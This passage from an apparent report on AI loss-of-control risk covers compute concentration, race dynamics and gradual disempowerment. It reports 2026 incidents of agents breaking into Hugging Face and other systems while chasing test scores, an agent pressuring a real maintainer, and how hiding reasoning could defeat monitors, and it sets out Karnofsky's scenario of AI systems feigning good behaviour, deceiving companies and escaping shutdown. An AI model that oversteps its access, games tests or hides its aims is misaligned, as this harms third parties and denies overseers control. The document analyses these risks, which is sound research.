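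Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but companies run agents in very large numbers, and it would produce about 43 break-ins per million runs. Detection was also worryingly slow. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not discover them until late July, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem in the same month, at a much higher rate. It ran a hacking test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sandbox.

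In the most serious case, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's finding that it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. To AISI's knowledge, nobody was harmed.

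Claude's figures of 10 runs in 122 for AISI and six in 141,006 for Anthropic aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts as well as break-ins and deliberately gave its agents internet access. Neither figure can be turned into a general rate of misbehaviour, because the results depend heavily on the task and on what the agents can reach.

### How well do the remedies work?

Most of these models ran without some of the protections that companies give their public products. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily its models broke into infrastructure. The models did so over 100 times less often with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write before they act, would have alerted its security team more than a day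 before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and it produced them after studying a recording of the attack, which made the attack easier to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. The estimate also depends on models continuing to write down their plans. The agents in July often did so openly, but a model that had learned to hide its reasoning would be harder to catch.

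Training can also correct bad behaviour, and AI systems can now do some of the research on how to do this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic had Claude look for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying users who try to trick them into breaking their rules.

Anthropic reports that Claude found methods that improved behaviour in all ten cases without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models more than four times larger. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between a model's initial score and a perfect score, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. Closing 85% of the gap would raise an initial score of 60 out of 100 to 94.

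This is some of the best evidence that alignment research can keep up with more capable models, since the same progress that makes AI systems dangerous would also speed up the work of fixing them. But it applies only to failures that people have already identified and can measure. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a better score may not mean better behaviour outside tests. A model with bad aims might also do alignment research badly on purpose, so people would need a way to check its work.

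Anthropic's three incidents are a further hint of progress, because only the newest model stopped when it identified its target as real. By then it had already compromised a company's application. Anthropic warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

### What a lasting loss would take

OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily lost control of particular agents. A loss of control over humanity's future would be far larger and last far longer.

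Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for severe loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. According to a summary of the report, AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without permission, but could not have made these very robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

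The events of July fit both halves of METR's conclusion, though an operation in which hundreds of agents cooperated for days was not small. The agents got out without permission, but OpenAI began containing them about a day after it realised what was happening. It could do this because the agents depended on test runs that it could end. To survive a shutdown, agents would need enough computing power to keep working, on computers whose owners could not find them or would not turn them off.

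They would also need a reason to keep going. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, which would be of little use to them after the test. Anthropic likewise found no evidence in its incidents that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. In Carlsmith's terms, these systems clearly had agency, but it is doubtful that they cared about anything for long enough to want lasting power. That could change as companies train agents for projects that last months. The agents that dropped their own tasks to collect access for the group were already gathering resources useful for many goals.

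Loss of control would be worldwide only if AI systems also defeated the efforts of many governments and companies, some with powerful AI of their own, or if people depended on the systems so heavily that they could not switch them off without serious harm. METR's assessment deliberately left out the indirect ways in which AI might weaken human control, so its conclusion is little evidence about whether people will become that dependent.

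The known incidents may not be the worst ones. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure, and the search might have missed an agent that was better at hiding.

AI capabilities and the ability to correct AI systems have both advanced quickly, so it is hard to say which the trend favours. In 2025, models blackmailed a fictional executive in a scenario that researchers had carefully arranged. A year later, hundreds of agents found unknown security flaws and broke into a real company without anyone suggesting it. The difference is partly because companies now give agents longer tasks and more tools, but the models have also become much better at hacking.

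Companies have mostly fixed problems after incidents. OpenAI did not require monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning in all tests and training involving tools until after the attack on Hugging Face. The September escape led to further repairs. Companies can keep learning this way as long as they can undo each failure. The incidents of 2026 therefore give little reason to think that $p_3$ is close to 1 for today's systems. They are much weaker evidence about a future system that could stop people from making repairs.

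## Does concentrated computing power make takeover more likely?

OpenAI could shut down its runaway agents in July because they were running on computers that it controlled. All AI systems depend on compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run them. A few companies hold most of the world's compute, and it is possible to argue from this to a takeover in five steps:

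1. Frontier models cost so much that only a few developers can build them.
2. Copies of those few models come to do most of the world's AI work, and they all share the same flaws.
3. Once AI systems do the research, the developer with the most compute improves its models fastest, so its lead grows.
4. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage over every rival.
5. Whatever directs that compute, a person or an AI system, then directs everything else.

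There is good evidence for the claim about cost, much weaker evidence for a growing lead, and almost none for the claims about dominance.

### Who holds the compute

The estimates below are for December 2025 and come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The last column compares each estimate with the total operating worldwide, which was probably about 16 million H100-equivalents. That total is a rougher estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

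| Developer | Compute in use (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, and the systems that choose what people see on services like Instagram.

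Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies. Some of these cloud companies also compete with them in AI.

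The United States has far more AI computing power than any other country. It acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. Epoch's shares imply that the United States has about seven times China's compute, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16.

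Compute may soon become more concentrated. Epoch gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. After $t$ years their share is

$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which is about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable AI compute as early as 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Both predictions require the money to keep flowing. But a crash would not necessarily spread compute more widely. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals, as happened with American railways.

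### The price of the frontier

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. Few companies can raise such sums, so this part of the argument is well supported, at least while progress depends on increasing amounts of compute.

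Staying close behind the frontier is much cheaper. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most of the leading Chinese developers release their best models openly, so anyone can download them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable connections), because its developers chose their training data carefully. That is far from matching Grok 4 on every task, but the high cost of building frontier models evidently doesn't keep their abilities exclusive for long.

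### One flaw, many copies

Copies of one model tend to share its faults, whereas people hired for the same job have more varied weaknesses. In Anthropic's incidents, all four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong in the same way.

Yet copies of the same model do not always act the same way, because their behaviour also depends on what they have read and their task. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to attack Hugging Face while others joined in. Several models took part, however, so differences between the models may partly explain this.

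Concentration makes shared flaws worse, but it isn't their only cause, so adding more companies wouldn't necessarily make flaws more varied. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models from several developers misbehaved in similar ways. These developers all use broadly similar training methods and data.

A few models do not yet do most AI work, at least as measured by compute. The five largest developers used less than half of total compute, and OpenAI spent roughly half of its share on research and training rather than serving users. Epoch's growth figures make it plausible that a few models will do most AI work by the end of the decade.

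### Would the leader's lead grow?

The United States has had at least seven times as much compute as China for years but leads it by only about half a year, so compute alone doesn't decide who is ahead. Ideas spread between companies, and followers can copy what has already worked. However, 80,000 Hours attributes much of China's success to American chips, so China might fall further behind without them.

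A defender of the argument can answer that automated research will change this. Suppose that AI systems do all the research at one company, and that each time the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of its AI software doubles $r$ times. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software further. If $r = 2$, each doubling of the research total takes half as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If $r = 1/2$, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, so progress slows. The threshold is $r = 1$, and nobody knows whether a fully automated laboratory would be above or below it.

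The calculation leaves out experiments, which also use compute. Epoch has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of its models. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. That would slow the feedback loop, but it would make owning the most chips even more valuable.

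A short lead could also matter more if progress sped up. If AI research at the leading company became ten times faster, a rival six months behind would then be five years behind at today's rate of progress. But this holds only if the rival doesn't speed up too, and it would have similar research systems six months later. The leader would have to do something decisive in those six months or keep its methods secret for much longer than anyone has so far.

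### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that enough AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he estimates how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run with the compute used to train it.

His calculation is short. If training takes $10^{30}$ operations and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second, the training compute is enough for

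$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 317 \text{ million years}$$

of work by a single copy, or one year of work by 317 million copies. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population of five billion.

Each part of this depends on an assumption:

- *Training needs $10^{30}$ operations.* Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He uses about ten times her central estimate of the compute available for training in 2036.
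- *Running a copy needs $10^{14}$ operations per second.* This is a tenth of her central estimate.
- *The developer still has the training chips* and can run copies on them as efficiently as it trained the model.
- *Each copy works as well as a skilled person* who does their job remotely from a computer.
- *The copies coordinate against people.* Karnofsky simply stipulates this, in order to ask what would happen next.

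The number of copies that can run at the same time also depends on how long training took. If the developer finished training in three months instead of a year, it must have had four times as many chips, which could run nearly 1.3 billion copies at once.

The total is very sensitive to the first two assumptions:

| Operations for training | Operations per second per copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
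| $10^{30}$ | $10^{14}$ | 317 million |
| $10^{30}$ | $10^{15}$ | 32 million |
| $10^{28}$ | $10^{14}$ | 3.2 million |
| $10^{28}$ | $10^{15}$ | 320,000 |

If human-level AI turns out to be cheap to train, takeover may not be any less likely. The compute used to train it would run fewer copies, but more companies could afford to build it, and they could add copies by buying or renting more chips.

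An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. Running 317 million would take about 32 million H100s at full speed. That is twice the number of H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.7 million. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute every year, it would reach 32 million early in 2028, though chips rarely run near their peak, so in practice it would need more of them and take longer. A single company could therefore realistically have the hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies, if the estimate of compute per copy is right. That estimate is doubtful, because nobody knows how much compute human-level work will take, and current models already use far more on hard problems by reasoning about them at length.

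Even a large number of AI systems wouldn't necessarily have power, because people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky answers that the systems could behave well until they were ready, and meanwhile find a place to run that was safe from shutdown. They might pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or send a company false reports while using its machines for their own purposes. They could then make money, build weapons and become too dangerous to attack.

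This would be a serious threat if hundreds of millions of AI systems were all working towards it, so the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that they would coordinate. The cooperation in the July attack gives that assumption some support, but those agents were all taking the same kind of test, and some still refused to join in. It would be much harder for hundreds of millions of copies to plan in secret for months without a single one revealing the plan. They might manage it if training had given them all the same long-term goal, so the argument again depends on what training instils.

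### From a lead to dominance

A large lead in technology has not always produced dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. It did not use those four years to stop the Soviet programme, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because few Americans wanted another war. An AI system might be less restrained, and superhuman AI could help in every field at once. But it would still need time to turn designs into factories and weapons.

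In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival control of the world. Large data centres are easy targets because they cannot move and depend on outside electricity. Their owners also depend on chips from abroad, and Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war over Taiwan could suddenly stop the leading project from expanding.

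None of this rules out a decisive strategic advantage. A system that could disable other countries' defences before they noticed would not be vulnerable to sabotage. But the argument depends on such a system existing, and we cannot conclude from the figures on compute that one will.

Step 5 also requires that no one have authority over whoever holds the compute. OpenAI now rents chips from Microsoft and Oracle, which buy them from Nvidia and need electricity and permits to run them. A court can freeze the assets of any of these companies. For compute to bring power over everything else, its holder would first have to escape all these constraints, so step 5 largely assumes the takeover it is supposed to explain.

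### Few factories, few switches

The same concentration can support the opposite conclusion. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than any other ingredient of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects that a seller can count and withhold. Very large data centres are also hard to hide. Very few companies supply the machines that make the chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

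A government could therefore require companies to report their largest training runs, direct more compute to safety research, or cut off anyone who broke the rules. Borretti has this sort of fact in mind when he asks how something so centralised can be inevitable. His question is a good objection to the idea that nobody could stop frontier development, but it leaves open whether the few governments that could stop it ever will.

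American export controls, the closest thing to a real test, have limited how much compute China can get. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

Smuggling has weakened the export controls on chips but probably not defeated them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The $3.2 billion difference represents a lot of chips, but it is small compared with worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, which is approaching $1 trillion a year.

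More worryingly, China's models have stayed only about six months behind despite chip controls. Limits on chips can reduce the number of AI systems a country runs without much reducing the capability of its best model. A worldwide limit might work better because there would be no unrestricted leader to copy, but more efficient algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given level of capability.

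Controls are also better at stopping a dangerous model from being built than at catching one that has escaped. Frontier training needs a few enormous sites, but a finished model can run in far more places. The United States alone has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Karnofsky warns that if the world builds vast numbers of chips but carefully restricts human-level AI to a small fraction of them, a single escaped system could rent or hack the rest and multiply quickly. This suggests that governments would have to limit the number of chips, or be able to switch them off, as well as restrict which models companies run.

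Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed such a switch in 2025. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to all chips or none, so the switch would not give the bodies the power to shut down one company and spare another. He thought this could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Nobody has built it, and every major power would have to trust the arrangement.

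In the chain of four claims, concentrated compute could raise $p_3$, the probability that people cannot keep or regain control, because a hostile system would have fewer targets to capture. It could also lower $p_3$, because people would have fewer sites to guard or shut down.

### If AI obeys, whom does it obey?

Some optimists think developers will find AI easier to control than people. A company can decide everything an AI system reads during training and choose exactly what to reward. It can try thousands of instructions on the same copy, resetting the copy after each one, and can directly alter the system's internal workings. No employer could do this to an employee, and AI systems have no legal right to object.

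These advantages make research on AI behaviour much quicker than research on human behaviour. They don't guarantee success, because developers may have thousands of ways to change a system without knowing which ones to use. A system that gained access to its own files could also change itself in the same ways.

If the optimists are right, an AI takeover becomes less likely, but the danger of people using AI to seize power grows. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people could do this. Coups have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them might obey. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly build an army or civil service of AI systems loyal to him personally. A company's leaders could make their models secretly loyal to them, and the models would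 stay loyal after governments and armies adopted them. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking or political strategy.

Such a coup would not count as loss of control, since somebody would be in charge, but the result could be much the same for everyone else. Compute concentration contributes directly to the danger of exclusive access, and automation within companies adds to it. If a thousand researchers build a model, one of them may notice a secret loyalty and tell a journalist, but that becomes less likely if AI systems do most of the work, because only a handful of people might know about it.

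Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful systems. The first two measures would also help with misaligned AI, since a method that finds a loyalty planted by a chief executive might also find a goal that arose by accident. But wider access gives more people the chance to misuse the system or let it escape.

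### One project or several?

Some people who worry about an AI race want governments to merge the leading developers into one project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. A single project could stop for six months without a domestic rival overtaking it, and it would have fewer sites to secure. But a fault in its main model, a successful theft or a corrupt leader could affect nearly all frontier AI at once. The project might also intensify the international race if other countries saw it as a bid for dominance.

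Having several projects creates more chances for something to go wrong, but also leaves others able to respond. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each project has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. With one dominant project, there is a 90% chance that nobody can recover from the failure, so the risk of a permanent loss is $0.05 \times 0.9 = 4.5\%$. With five independent projects, let $x$ be the chance that the others fail to contain an escape. The risk is then

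$$1 - (1 - 0.05x)^5$$

This is about 3.7% if $x$ is 15%, which makes several projects safer than one, and about 7.3% if $x$ is 30%, which makes several projects more dangerous. The comparison depends on whether the other developers' AI systems would help contain the escaped one.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power protects people from any one company or government, but doesn't help if the AI systems on every side have more in common with each other than with people and are willing to cooperate. The formula also holds only if the projects fail independently, which they won't if they all use the same flawed methods. Both points weaken the case for several projects but don't support having only one, since a single project would have the same flaws and no independent system to check it.

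Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the real catastrophe would be a small number of companies controlling AI. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused the leaders of rival companies of encouraging fears of extinction so that governments would write rules that shut out open models. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so whoever controlled those assistants could shape what whole societies believe. Meta released its models openly at the time and stood to gain from this argument, but the danger he described doesn't depend on his motives. Open models reduce that danger by giving people alternatives, but a developer can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, because it can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

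Buterin takes a position between LeCun's and that of people who want a single project. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he favours speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't need a central authority, such as better vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software mathematically proven to be secure. These would help against an AI takeover as well as against human attackers. Removing security holes from most computers would make it harder for an AI system to spread, and cleaning the air in buildings would make it harder for one to threaten people with a pandemic.

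Buterin's approach works best when attackers and defenders have similar technology. The public would usually defend itself with models about six months older than the best ones, and that lag would matter far more if automated research greatly sped up progress. Buterin himself doubts that many competing superhuman systems would stay in balance. But he reported that in nine informal polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single group monopolise it, though his followers are not a random sample. A delay would have to bind all the leading developers, because if it bound only half of them, the others would pull ahead and compute would become even more concentrated. Even if it bound everyone, several developers would still be competing when it ended, and each would have a commercial reason to let its AI systems make more decisions.

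## Could competition end human control without a takeover?

People could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it and nobody wanted that to happen. A developer might cut corners because a rival was close behind, and a company might let AI make its decisions because its competitors already did.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team can trade safety for speed, and the fastest team wins. The model has five variables:

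- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
- $\mu$ is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- $s$ is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- $e$ is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

A team's score is its capability $c$ minus its safety level $s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

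Take two teams with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and suppose that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with complete precautions. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, and a win is worth nearly 1 to it, so it gains about 0.01. The cost is an extra 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to 0.005. The cut pays, so the team makes it, and its rival does the same. As safety falls, a win is worth less, and further cuts stop paying when

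$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

(or never start paying, if this is 1 or more). Here $s = 1/2$, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, but neither can do better by restoring its precautions alone.

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when $\mu = 1$:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
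|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and they are unlikely to win against many others.

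In this model, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak gambles more, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. With full knowledge and an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The model covers only knowledge of capability, so this result doesn't apply to every kind of openness between AI companies. If the teams could check each other's precautions, they could agree to keep them all and both would gain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with shared technology and mergers. The companies that called for a slower pace in 2026 wanted something similar but had no way to verify it.

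The model doesn't make disaster inevitable either. If $\mu$ is 2 instead of 1, the two hostile teams that know nothing about capability keep all their precautions. The model also assumes that precautions can only slow a team down, but better safety work might have let OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it. The model is most convincing for precautions that customers never notice.

### Which AI systems spread

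Competition also affects which AI systems companies keep and copy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is natural selection in the full sense because it meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly.

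Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A cuckoo that tricks another bird into raising its young is selfish in this sense. He imagines that most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while a few tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy the instruction. Managers who have checked an agent's work for months without finding a mistake will also stop checking, because checks cost money.

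Even a slight advantage compounds. Suppose the careless agents start as 1% of the total and spread 5% faster than the others in each round of copying. They will make up half after about 94 rounds, less than two years if a round takes a week. But a slight penalty can cancel the advantage. If inspectors remove 5% of the careless agents in each round, the factor of 1.05 falls to $1.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.998$, and the careless agents very slowly die out.

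Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, make a broader version of this reply. Domesticated animals also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people decide which ones breed, and they often choose docile ones. Farmers compete hard with each other without producing aggressive cows. AI developers also redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from rivals, while natural selection mostly works through small, blind changes. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI systems need not become ruthless even if the companies building them compete fiercely.

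Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes a similar distinction that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Today's AI is much closer to the breeder scenario. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most salient selection pressure on the most powerful systems comes from the training objective, which developers choose. The report adds that competition between AI agents could strengthen selection.

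So selection doesn't have to favour selfish AI, but breeders can unintentionally select for traits they don't want. Dog breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. OpenAI wanted agents that solved tasks, but its training reinforced cheating. A company that keeps whichever agent earns the most also controls selection, and it has little reason to remove traits that hurt only outsiders.

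Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. People could prevent this by controlling who copies AI systems and where the copies run, which is a much narrower task than removing competition from the economy.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but being useful also protects them when they aren't trying to.

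In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make things that people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves might do far more damage before it died out. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order.

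In a country funded mostly by taxes on wages, companies could replace workers with AI, and the government could tax their AI profits instead. It might collect more revenue than before, but that revenue would no longer depend on a healthy and educated workforce. The government would pay an allowance to people without jobs, so the citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it for their income. Their strikes would not halt production, and their protests could not win over an automated police force. Elections would continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Every step could be legal, and many would be popular.

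Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process), makes the same comparison and recommends passing the tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of states like Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are mostly fairly well off but have little say in how they are governed, which fits the argument better. Norway also has plenty of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one.

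Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place before it. But a token tax alone wouldn't be enough, because it would replace people's lost income without restoring their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution just moves the problem to the state, which people must then rely on to keep serving their interests. They also doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep each other in check. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes for decades.

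Competition could start to erode human control before AI can replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

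In Bales's terms, the result would be disenfranchisement at first, then incapacitation if people could no longer afford land or energy. Chin and colleagues consider this kind of disempowerment similar to what they call loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. In the example, voters could reverse the early steps fairly easily. The later steps would be much harder to reverse, because few people would still know how to run a ministry and the government would have little to fear from refusing voters' demands.

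### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as passive, including the feedback that makes things worse but not the resistance that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects more resistance, partly because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also doubts that the change would be global and uniform, since Europe, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

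His objection is a good argument against inevitability because it shows many points at which events could go differently. It is less reassuring about the outcome, since the machine-breakers lost and Jedlička himself thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict. Competition might also reduce the differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

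People have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see and when people may be getting richer. By the time they want to resist, employers may be able to ignore a strike. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, though they believe people can still intervene. They suggest measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and building AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They admit that limits on AI would mostly delay the problem, because every useful limit costs companies money and gives them a reason to get around it.

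### Would owning the machines be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep their power by owning the AI economy, even if its profits let them live without jobs. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people built and owned.

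Even a small loss of ownership in each round of investment would eventually matter. If newcomers take 1% of the original owners' share of the economy each round, the owners' share after $t$ rounds is $0.99^t$, which is a half after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. The owners may still get richer because the whole economy is growing, but they have less and less say in what it does. They would also struggle to supervise what they owned. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and with AI managers they would be as far behind as the chief executive in Aguirre's analogy.

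The gap in this argument is that the aristocracy lost its position to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if AI systems held wealth of their own or ran companies that no person really directed. Governments can forbid AI systems from owning wealth and try to prevent such companies. But ownership is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it, so owners would still depend on the state. And most people own too little to live on, so even if capital protected its owners perfectly, it would protect only a minority.

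### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case that people will stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. A laboratory can invent a method in months, but turning it into useful products takes longer, and organisations, especially those where mistakes can be fatal, change more slowly still.

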